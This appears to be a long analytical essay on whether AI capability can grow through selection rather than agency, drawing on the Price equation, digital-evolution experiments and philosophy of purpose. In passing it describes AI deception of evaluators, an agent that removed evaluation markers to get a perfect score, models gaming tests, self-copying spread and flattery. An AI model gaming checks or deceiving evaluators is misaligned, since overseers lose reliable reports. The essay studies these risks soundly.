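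Fisher's theorem also concerns only the part of the change in fitness that selection causes, as Price established. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) recounts that many biologists first thought it described the total change, then rejected it when simple models showed that mean fitness can fall. Gardner's example of such a fall is a population in which selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads.

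The same could happen to coding agents that share a server. Suppose greedy agents, which grab processor time, finish 12 tasks an hour and modest ones finish 10 when a tenth of the agents are greedy. When nine tenths are greedy, they overload the server, so greedy agents finish 7 and modest ones 5. Greedy agents always finish more than modest ones, so if the engineers copy whichever agents finish the most tasks, greedy agents spread and the average falls from 10.2 tasks an hour to 6.8. *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) gives a formula for the total change in mean fitness that includes terms for a worsening environment, crowding and mutation.

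### Training one model instead of breeding many

AI companies make large models mainly by training a single model with gradient descent, rather than by breeding variants. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect performance, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that the Price equation describes this process too.

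The argument starts by rewriting the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example with three variants, each extra copy raises *w* by 1/2, the variance is 2/3, and their product is the familiar 1/3. If the variants become more and more alike, the slope of the line through them turns into the slope of the performance curve at a single point, which is what gradient descent calculates. Frank writes the general form as

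Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* stands for the parameters and *f* for the slope of performance. *M* rescales the step in each direction. In natural selection it reflects how much the population varies in that direction, and in some training methods, how sharply the performance curve bends. The term *b* covers other systematic influences, such as momentum from earlier steps, and *ξ* is random noise.

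Frank says this is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it shares the limits of the Price equation. Still, the structure makes it harder to dismiss the evolutionary account on the grounds that companies don't breed their models. Like a cull, a step of gradient descent uses only present performance and can lead to a dead end that a planner would have avoided. But it is much better directed than random copying errors, because it calculates which direction improves performance instead of relying on a lucky change. It also needs a measure of performance, which people choose in current AI development.

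### Programs that design their successors

Harris's own model covers systems that do more than vary at random. An AI system that writes its successor might produce something that barely resembles it, so Harris replaces small, reversible mutations with an endlessly branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. No branch leads back to an earlier program. People can't control which successors a program designs, but they decide which ones to run, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. Harris doesn't attribute intentions to the programs and treats what they design as a mechanical result of their code and the computer it runs on.

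Fitness in this model doesn't have to rise. In the simplest tree, every program designs exactly one successor. If each successor is a little worse than its designer, fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't help because there are no competing successors.

When the tree does branch, a program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descent multiplies per generation over an unlimited future. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If they start in equal numbers, B's line makes up only a quarter of the population after one generation, but it overtakes A's line after three and outnumbers it 512 to 3 after ten. B's line takes over because its lineage exponent is 2, while A's is 1.

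Nothing in the model requires program B to have considered its descendants, even though from outside it looks as if it gave up present success for the sake of better ones. Selection can therefore favour programs that design good successors without any of those programs aiming at long-run success. This depends on the losing program surviving its bad start. In Harris's model, a less fit program keeps a smaller share of the computing power, but in the company's weekly cull, B could be removed before its better descendants appeared.

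Harris also finds that fitness rises if every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces identical copies. If the programs' fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to that limit.

The proof works because locked copies preserve the population's progress. Once a very fit program appears, its locked line multiplies at the same high rate in every generation. Programs outside the most successful locked lines can't keep up, because even the fittest of them lose a fixed fraction of their offspring to locking. A company could do something similar by keeping an unmodified copy of every good version in the running population.

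Under a weaker condition, where every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the population's long-run growth has a guaranteed floor, but mean fitness can go up and down forever. Even locking doesn't guarantee convergence if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its descendants, including any that don't work, vastly outnumber the locked copies.

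The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes or how good the best reachable program is. If the first program and its descendants can design only mediocre successors, the population converges to mediocrity. The model also leaves out communication and strategy among AI systems, and it does not let one line reuse code from another. Harris acknowledges these simplifications, some of which, such as the ban on reusing code, are far from how people develop software.

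### How much does agency help?

Lo and Zhao's comparison of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution can be used to estimate how much is lost when nothing in the process looks for improvements. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and only individuals who chose it leave offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the same action dies out the first time that action fails. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, the share of members choosing each action therefore matches how often that action succeeds. If the first action succeeds 60 percent of the time, 60 percent of the members choose it.

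Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by dividing its members differently its growth regret. If the action succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the members choose it, the regret is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For *p* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4 it is 0.081, so the lineage multiplies by about 8 percent less per generation than it could.

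In the main simulation, the action's chance of success jumps from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new odds, and the rest still follow the old ones. The Darwinian population needs about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of its regret. For most of that time, the adapted lineage is still a minority. It gains only about 8 percent on its rival per generation, so it takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

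The Lamarckian population needs 22 generations, because all its badly adapted members close a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and pass on the improvement. If they close only a hundredth of the remaining gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations, longer than the Darwinian one. Slow learning makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection before learning has closed much of the gap.

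The agent-directed population needs only 6.2 generations. Its members learn as before, but first each generates a variant of itself that closes a random part of the gap, up to half. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction. That assumption explains the apparent large advantage of agency, since the agents in this case generate only one variant each and have nothing to choose between. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, a Lamarckian population that closed about 34 percent of the gap per generation, without any search, would adapt just as fast in the long run.

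The agents exercise agency in the strict sense only when they decide how many variants to generate. Going from five variants to ten reduces the generations they need only from 4.1 to 3.9, so the benefit of adding variants soon shrinks. When generating variants uses resources, the best number depends on the problem. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, it is nine if a single variant could close the whole gap, but three if it could close at most a fifth of it.

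In this comparison, agency therefore helps mostly by providing a direction to move in. An agent might know the direction because it understands the problem, but gradient descent can also provide one. Selection alone fails in one case, when no individual starts with the right behaviour. The Darwinian population then never adapts, while the other two do. But this is because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, which could introduce the missing behaviour without any agent.

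### Feedback

Capability doesn't affect the pace of improvement in any of these models, as Lo and Zhao mention. Their agents learn and search equally well in every generation, whereas a real system that became more capable might also become better at improving itself.

Suppose that each doubling of the total research work a company has put into its models so far gives *r* doublings of capability. Suppose also that the company's research speed is proportional to the capability of its best model, perhaps because a better model earns more revenue to spend on research. Each doubling then requires twice as much work as the one before, but the company works 2^*r* times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1 − *r*), times as long.

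If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

| | Each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (constant research speed) | 2 times as long | 24 months | 48 months | 512 years |
| *r* = 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 78 months |
| *r* = 1 | Equally long | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
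| *r* = 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months |

Growth speeds up if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is smaller. Even at 0.7, feedback produces far more growth than a constant research speed would. At 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen, so one of the assumptions must fail first. The company might run short of chips or electricity, or *r* might fall as the easy discoveries run out.

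For the same *r*, an AI agent that deliberately redesigns itself would produce the same growth curve as a company that sells software, buys more computers with the proceeds and never thinks about self-improvement. The agent might well achieve a higher *r*, which is another way agency could help without being necessary.

For the equation to hold, capability must mean whatever makes research go faster. A model that doubles its score on programming problems won't double the speed of research if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Researchers would have to measure the value of *r* for actual AI research.

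### Does selection raise capability or only fitness?

The main objection to explaining capability growth by selection is that selection raises whatever helps a variant leave more copies, which may not be capability. In the Price equation, if *z* is capability, selection raises it only when capability and fitness have a positive covariance.

Suppose the three variants that leave 1, 2 and 3 copies can solve 500, 400 and 300 programming problems that the engineers have never used for testing. The variant that solves the fewest might leave the most copies because it is the cheapest to run and customers care mostly about price. After one round, mean fitness has risen from 2 to 2.33, as before, but average capability has fallen from 400 problems to 367. Biology has many similar cases. For example, tapeworms lost the gut their distant ancestors had because an animal that lives in a host's intestine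 doesn't need to digest its own food.

When people choose which models to copy, capability and fitness tend to rise together, because AI companies test their models on hard problems and customers pay more for models that can solve them. Capability then rises because people want it and copy the models that have it, so this explanation still depends on people's goals. Where nobody controls the copying, the explanation fails, and one would have to show that more capable variants spread better than simple ones.

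Even where people control the copying, higher fitness can later stop reflecting greater capability. While coding models are poor, programming better may be the easiest way for them to raise their scores. Once they solve nearly every problem honestly, recognising the test files may be the only way left to gain points.

Lo and Zhao's model of a mistaken evaluator behaves similarly. Suppose the best division of the population is 60 percent, but the evaluator rewards agents for getting close to 55. Agents that start at 40 improve at first, and their true growth regret falls from 0.081 to 0.005, but it then stays there however close they get to 55. Selection by real outcomes would eventually correct the error, because a lineage at 60 percent still grows slightly faster. A smaller error does less harm per generation but takes longer to correct, because that growth advantage is smaller. In this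 example, a lineage at 60 percent that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

The gap between fitness and capability is more dangerous when variants can gain fitness by misleading people. In Harris's model of deception, a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving its evaluators. A program that gains 6 units of computing power by being useful and 5 more by overstating its ability to its evaluators would spread faster than an honest program that gains 8. Harris assumes that programs inherit capability and deceptiveness independently, so being deceptive makes a program neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population converges to the highest reachable fitness. Fitness is highest only when both contributions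 are at their highest, so selection maximises capability and deception together.

Harris provisionally advises basing copying on automatic tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which an agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. One of its descendants achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect such claims. This would have misled anyone who relied on the score, even though no human evaluator was deceived during the test.

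Harris's result depends heavily on the assumption that the two contributions are independent and add up. If deceiving evaluators took computing time away from useful work, the outcome would depend on which of the two earned programs more computing power. The result also depends on how good the evaluators are. If they caught every kind of deception that the programs could reach, and gave deceptive programs less computing power than honest ones, honesty would make the highest contribution on that side, and the same theorem would predict a population of capable and honest programs. If the evaluators caught only clumsy deception, the theorem would predict programs that deceive them in the ways they miss.

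## What do experiments show about capability that arises without planning?

Models such as Harris's show what selection does as long as useful variations keep appearing, but they can't show how often that happens or how hard an ability has to be before blind variation can no longer produce it. Researchers have studied these questions using small programs, simulated circuits and, in one case, a wheel that French students adjusted.

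Something improved in each of these experiments without anyone planning how, but the goal came from different places:

| What varied | What improved | Who supplied the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that copy themselves | Performance of logic functions | The experimenters, who rewarded nine functions |
| Randomly wired circuits | Addition of binary numbers | The experimenters, who listed the circuits they wanted |
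| The weights on a wheel | Speed | The experimenters, who paid for speed, and the participants, who tried to achieve it |
| Random code | Self-copying | Nobody |

### Easy functions on the way to a hard one

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in Avida, a software platform for "digital organisms". Each organism is a short program that copies itself with occasional errors, and each new copy replaces an existing organism. The experimenters wrote the ancestor by hand with 50 instructions, of which 15 made it copy itself and 35 did nothing. Every population began with 3,600 identical copies of this ancestor.

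The organisms compete for processing time, and those that get more of it copy themselves sooner. An organism gets extra time if it reads strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs the correct result of one of nine logic functions. The easiest functions double its time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplies it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation in the organisms' language is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU.

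After about 16,000 generations, EQU had evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned extra time, and it evolved in none of them. The second set of populations tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their organisms stayed shorter and reproduced faster.

A combination lock illustrates why the rewards for easier tasks made such a difference. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a program that performs EQU, and the organisms' language has 26 instructions. A lock with 16 dials and 26 letters on each has about 4 × 10^22 settings, too many to find the right one by random guessing. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right letter, opening the lock takes at most 416 tries. EQU is easier to find than the one right setting of a lock that doesn't click, since many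 different programs perform it. But the populations that got no rewards for easier tasks tried about a billion programs between them and found none that performed EQU.

The simpler functions provided feedback as the clicks did, though less directly. An organism received no reward for partial progress toward EQU, but it received extra computing time for performing simpler functions, and its descendants could reuse that code. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function, and simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35.

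No particular simple function was essential for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two simple functions at a time and ran ten populations for each of the 36 possible removals. EQU evolved in at least one of the ten populations for every removal, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall.

Some of the steps toward EQU were harmful. In the closely studied population, the last mutation before EQU appeared removed one of the organism's simple functions and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had this version of the program. Yet when Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation in this way.

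Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that lead towards EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that the failure of EQU to evolve without them confirmed this. That is a good answer about biology, but for the question of agency it matters that people chose the nine functions and set higher rewards for harder ones. The reward for EQU also had to be in place when EQU appeared, because in 20 of the 23 populations the mutation that completed it did enough damage elsewhere that it would have been harmful overall without the reward. But the experimenters never told the organisms how to perform EQU, and no organism was trying to do so.

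A company can likewise reward AI systems for easy tasks on the way to hard ones, so the lesson about intermediate rewards probably carries over. The search method carries over less well, because trying 12 million variants is practical when each has a few dozen instructions but not when each is a large language model. Gradient descent needs far fewer trials because it is better directed. A computer can also check a logic function exactly, whereas for an ability such as running a hospital, it isn't obvious which simpler abilities to reward or who could score them reliably.

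### Circuits made from earlier circuits

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) reports the same dependence on easier goals in a system with no organisms. The program models how new technologies grow out of old ones, as radio transmitters grew out of amplifiers and oscillators. It begins with one component, a NAND gate. At each step it wires together 2 to 12 existing components at random and compares the result with a list of wanted circuits. If the new circuit comes closer to a wanted one than any earlier circuit did, or does the same job at lower cost, the program keeps it as a component for later use.

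With a list that suited addition, the program found an 8-bit adder, which adds two eight-digit binary numbers, within 64,000 steps. A random search for the adder alone would have had practically no chance of finding it, because over 10^177,554 functions have the same number of inputs and outputs.

Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder, which adds a single column of digits and handles the carry, from the list. Without it, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps, although it kept any circuit that came closer to one than earlier circuits had. Partial credit toward the hard goal apparently couldn't replace an easier goal that was worth reaching for itself.

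The choice of easier goals also mattered. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. An adder for long numbers repeats the same small circuit many times, and a random function gives the program nothing to repeat. A long and varied list of goals also slowed the program down, and with a more general set, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder.

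The list therefore contained a good deal of knowledge. Arthur and Polak could keep the items they thought useful for building adders because people already knew how adders work. Nobody can confidently write such a list for an ability that nobody yet knows how to produce. They say the needs would ideally have come from agents living in the simulated world, but they used a list to avoid that complication.

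AI developers also build new systems out of working parts, and this experiment shows that doing so can quickly produce useful results even when the parts are combined at random. In evolutionary program search with language models, the changes are guided by what the model has learned from a great deal of human code. Such a search may therefore need fewer intermediate goals than Arthur and Polak's did, but we can't determine how many fewer from their experiment.

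### A faster wheel

In an experiment that Maxime Derex and three colleagues published in 2019, French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings. The students took part in 14 chains of five people, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first person in a chain began by seeing the previous participant's last two settings and the resulting speeds. The researchers paid participants for their own speeds and for those of the next person in the chain.

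On their last attempt, the first participants in the chains reached an average of 123.6 metres per hour. The fifth participants reached 145.7, which shortens the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible speed was about 154.

After their attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which of each pair would be faster. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last people 4.5, where guessing would give 3.3. The wheels had improved a great deal, but participants' understanding of them had not. In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but speeds rose at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass lies. People who inherited a theory about one of these factors understood that one better and the other one worse.

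The result about understanding is disputed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a member of a team that repeated the experiment in France, points out a flaw in the test. One of the three possible answers, that there was no difference between the two wheels, was always wrong. Participants who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often would have lost marks whatever they understood. The team used longer tests without that option and found that both understanding and speed rose along the chains.

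People might understand the wheel better because they have seen better wheels, so the correlation doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement. But the flat understanding scores in the original experiment don't show that understanding was useless. Even the first participants did better than guessing, and Derex and colleagues noted that people didn't choose their settings at random. Sensible hunches about where to put the weights surely prevented many bad attempts.

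Whoever is right about that, all of the participants were agents. They wanted a fast wheel, compared results and changed their settings. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether improvement needs understanding, but not about whether it needs agency. It is still relevant to AI, because an engineer who keeps a change to a model's training because the scores went up, without knowing why, is in much the same position as the students. A company full of such engineers could produce systems that none of them understands. But the wheel had only two properties that mattered and gave a clear result within half a minute, so improving it without understanding it was much easier than it is with a large AI model.

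### Random code that copies itself

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which strings of bytes were never scored or rewarded. The researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and separated the two halves again. The programming language, an extension of the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck, includes instructions that copy a byte from one place to another, so a string can overwrite parts of itself and of its partner as the program runs.

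Occasionally a replicator appears, a string that copies itself over its partner. Both copies can then do the same to their next partners, and replicators can soon fill the soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw such a takeover within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

They argued that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another, and that luck in the starting strings or in random mutation plays a small part. When they switched mutation off and fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, replicators took over in about half the runs. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000. If the starting strings had often included a replicator, takeovers would probably have been more common, since a single hand-written replicator took over in 22 percent of runs of that length.

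In July 2026, a Google team that included two of the original researchers revised this explanation. The earlier experiment could notice replicators only after they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests a single string by running it with random partners several times in a row and checking how much of it survives. They counted how many strings each method went through, on average, before the first replicator appeared:

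| Method | Strings tested |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Drawing new strings of uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Drawing new strings in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

Drawing whole new strings adds much more randomness than the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gentler changes. They gave each byte only a 1 in 200 chance of being altered, which is less change than the soup produces. With the best mix of bytes, they still needed only 1.9 million strings to find a replicator. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but it is necessary for them to spread. When the team limited how programs could combine copied fragments, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

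*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that the computer scientist John Koza had already noticed random search finding replicators among Lisp programs. One can object that the fastest methods in the table had help, since the people who chose the mix of bytes knew that a replicator needs instructions. Even so, the soup now looks like two processes, a search that is mostly luck followed by a takeover through selection. Selection among replicators can't explain how the first replicator arises, because it has nothing to work on until one exists.

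Chance alone can produce only so much here, as with EQU. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a variant of the language. When they put a replicator into the soup, its copies often took over, but no replicator arose from random code in billions of executions. By contrast, a version of the language Forth allows a one-byte replicator, and in almost every run replicators took over within 1,000 rounds.

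The researchers in this experiment chose a language in which copying is easy and kept the computer running, but they set no target and favored no particular string. Self-replicating strings emerged anyway. A string can fill the soup with its copies without being able to do anything else, so the result is good evidence that fitness can rise without a goal, but poor evidence that broad competence can.

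The takeover is more relevant to AI systems than the search, because a large model is far too big to appear by chance. If a model or an agent built on it became able to copy itself between computers, that ability would come from training on human text and tasks. The soup experiment suggests that the versions that copied themselves most successfully could then spread without anyone wanting them to.

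### Adding tasks to the soup

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) reintroduced a target in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in code for the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to compute. A program that computes its polynomial correctly for three inputs becomes more likely to interact with another program. Unlike in Avida, solving the task doesn't speed up copying. A program that can copy itself will eventually overwrite one that solves the task but can't copy itself.

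Over a million rounds, the programs came to both copy themselves and solve tasks, but the number of solved tasks temporarily fell. The first successful replicators used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying and crowded out programs that could solve tasks. For a while, fitness and capability covaried negatively, which in the Price equation lets selection lower capability. Then a more compact kind of replicator took over. It needed only a few bytes to copy itself, which left room for code that computes, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

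The compact replicators took over sooner when solving tasks gave an advantage. They still took over when Cicala and colleagues removed that advantage, because they survive mutations better. Selection for copying that withstands mutations had made room for computation as a by-product.

In this experiment, populations that worked on a single hard polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even when Cicala and colleagues rewarded them for each small improvement. Populations could solve hard polynomials when 5 percent of the pairings drew a partner from the whole soup, which let code spread from groups working on easier polynomials to groups working on harder ones. Arthur and Polak's result with the missing full adder is consistent with this. A developer who wants a hard ability may get further by rewarding a range of simpler abilities than by rewarding each step closer to the hard one.

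People supplied the polynomials, the logic functions and the list of circuits. In these experiments, programs became good at something other than copying only where somebody had rewarded it. The experiments are small and don't prove that a target must come from a person. Natural environments reward sharper eyes and better memories, although nobody set those as goals.

For AI, the closest thing to such an environment may be the market. One customer pays for a corrected spelling, another for a short function, a third for a six-hour repair. Each is an agent with a goal, but none needs to want AI systems to become more capable in general. Together they could still provide the series of rewards for easier and harder tasks that Lenski and colleagues set up by hand. None of these experiments tested whether the easy tasks that people pay for lead on to the hard ones, as full adders lead to longer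 adders.

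## Is selection itself a kind of goal-directed agency?

Suppose a flask holds a billion bacteria, and chance mutations have made 100 of them resistant to an antibiotic. A researcher adds the antibiotic, which kills all but those 100, and the survivors keep dividing. After about 23 doublings, which take fast-growing bacteria roughly half a day, the flask holds a billion cells again, now resistant. The researcher switches to a second antibiotic, and the same thing happens. No cell is looking for ways to survive, although the population behaves as if it were. The resistant cells already had their mutations before the researcher added each drug.

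Examples like this one support an objection to the contrast between agents and processes. If a process reliably reaches a certain kind of outcome and recovers from obstacles, one can argue that it already has a goal in every sense that matters. Explaining capability growth by selection would then still involve an agent, but the agent would be the process that improves the models rather than the models themselves.

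### Purpose as feedback

The idea behind the objection goes back to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between where they are and where they are heading.

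In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour without looking at what produces it. They call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards some final condition. A clock's movement has no final condition, so it isn't purposeful in this sense, even though someone built the clock for a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully, and it also uses negative feedback, which means that it keeps correcting its course according to its remaining error.

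The bacteria come fairly close to this. The more vulnerable cells there are, the more the drug changes the population, and the change stops once every cell is resistant because the drug has nothing left to kill. That looks like error correction, although nothing in the flask measures an error. But that difference doesn't count under a definition that ignores inner workings, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that theirs is relatively vague.

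They also distinguish behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The bacterial population is at best like the amoeba, since it responds to the drug in the flask today and not to the one the researcher will add next week. So selection differs from a cat's behaviour even under an account of purpose broad enough to include torpedoes.

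### Optimisation without an optimiser

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* offers a more careful definition. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, it works its way back to 1.414. (If someone overwrites it with −3, the program settles on minus the square root of two, so there are limits to what it can recover from.)

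The flask fits this definition. If the researcher removes half the resistant cells, the rest still take over. A dose that kills every cell puts the population outside the range from which it can recover.

Flint doesn't conclude that every optimising system is an agent. A tree grows towards its full size, and can sprout again if cut at the base, but it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that gets optimised. In a room where a robot moves a vase, the robot is the first part and the vase is the second. Flint also asks how easily a tiny change would give the system a new target. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball in a valley roll to a different part of it.

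Flint suggests that being easy to redirect may be a sign of something like agency. The bacteria are a problem for this idea, because swapping a few milligrams of one drug for another redirects the population towards a different kind of resistance. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem had a similar problem, since a rule that picks outcomes at random can also be easy to redirect.

The objection is therefore right that selection and agents have something in common. The research group Dovetail describes an agent as a special type of optimisation process that is "trying" to bring about changes in a way that a ball rolling into a valley is not. But its page *Defining optimization* acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, so we can't settle by definition whether selection is a kind of agency.

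Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection from control. Demski uses "selection" for any process that tries out options, gets feedback on each and then tries more. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to make it a good one. A chess program is a controller that contains a selection process. It must play well in the game at hand, so it considers many moves before making one. Demski counts evolution as selection, but not as a clear case, because every generation matters as it happens. Demski also suspects that the distinction may be between two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of thing.

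Goal-directed agency needs some model of what will happen, and the flask of bacteria has none. A chess program can try a terrible move in its model of the board and lose nothing, but in the flask every vulnerable cell is exposed to the actual drug and dies. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* describes outer optimisation processes in general as evaluating actual consequences instead of modelling expected ones.

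### Does it help to call selection an agent?

Dennett would ask whether treating a system as if it had goals helps us predict what it does. He called this taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that the system has beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever is sensible given them. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win, and looks for its best move, will predict its play far better than someone who tries to trace its circuits. If the stance gives reliable enough predictions, Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about whether the system really has a goal.

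Gardner (2019) defends talk of agents in biology on similar grounds. People often find a logical problem easy once someone restates it in terms of agents with goals, so biologists who think this way notice patterns they would miss by tracking gene frequencies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called the habit "Darwinian paranoia". According to the abstract of *Agential thinking*, Dennett considered this phrase brilliant propaganda against a useful way of thinking.

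Whether it is useful to assume that a population of bacteria wants to survive depends on what one wants to predict. Someone who assumes this will correctly predict that the population becomes resistant to one drug, and then to another. But suppose a researcher adds both drugs at once. If one cell in ten million is resistant to each drug, and the two mutations are independent, a flask of a billion cells has about 100 cells resistant to the first drug and 100 resistant to the second. Only one flask in 100,000 will contain a cell resistant to both, so nearly every population dies out.

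The intentional stance misleads about selection when success requires a step that brings no immediate benefit. A burglar who faces two locked doors will open the first even though it gets him nothing until the second is open too. Bacteria exposed to two drugs at once can't acquire resistance to one drug at a time if either drug alone is deadly, because a cell that resists only one still dies.

The philosopher Samir Okasha examines such cases in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He separates treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. According to a review by Robert A. Wilson (2019), Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second tends to cause confusion. We can say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, because its traits have "unity of purpose", meaning that they evolved by contributing to one overall goal,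 the fitness of the cactus. In some flowering plants, however, mitochondrial genes make the plant male-sterile because this helps those genes spread, and it would be odd to call sterility a goal of the plant.

A population has even less unity. Resistance spreads because resistant cells leave more descendants, whether or not this is good for the population. The greedy coding agents on the shared server spread even though the average agent finished fewer tasks. This is hard to explain if selection is an agent that wants more tasks finished.

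In his reply to Okasha, Gardner argues that Fisher's theorem identifies the individual organism as an agent that maximises its own fitness. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, reports Okasha's answer that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha's argument is stronger, since mean fitness can fall even when the theorem holds. Okasha concludes that there is no general proof that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to show it case by case.

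Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires and are still agents, so a little conflict among a plant's genes shouldn't disqualify the plant. This objection makes it harder to say where agency begins, but it gives little support to the idea that selection is an agent. Veit agrees with Okasha that this way of speaking probably does more harm than good, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

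Harris rejects talk of intentions even for AI programs that design their own successors, because what they do is mechanical. But a chess program's moves are just as mechanical, and we still predict them best by assuming that it wants to win, so being mechanical isn't enough to rule out talk of intentions. The programs in Harris's model, though, don't adjust their designs to what people or other programs do, so assuming that they have intentions wouldn't improve any prediction about them. It might improve predictions about a real system that read its evaluators' instructions before it designed a successor.

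### Interests and imposed ends

Boudry thinks selection gives things interests but isn't itself an agent. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he argues that genes have interests, in a sense that requires no consciousness, because how common they become depends on their effects. A moth's deceptive wing pattern serves the moth's genes in this way. A language model that deceives a user has no such stake once a company has deployed it, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. Boudry calls this the mere appearance of deception. He argued similarly in his dispute with Müller and colleagues.

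By this standard, a gene for antibiotic resistance has an interest and a chess program doesn't, even though only the chess program looks ahead. But instrumental convergence requires only that a system choose actions for their expected effects, not that it have something at stake. The book-translating system had a reason to stay on because it would translate more books, whether or not anyone would ever copy it. People also pursue goals that don't help spread their genes, as celibate monks do.

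Boudry can answer that natural selection still built the monk's motives. But that answer relies on the history of selection, and language models have such a history too. If users prefer a model that flatters them, the company may build its next model on that one. Boudry's argument is stronger for a single deployed copy, because its parameters usually stay the same whatever it tells a user.

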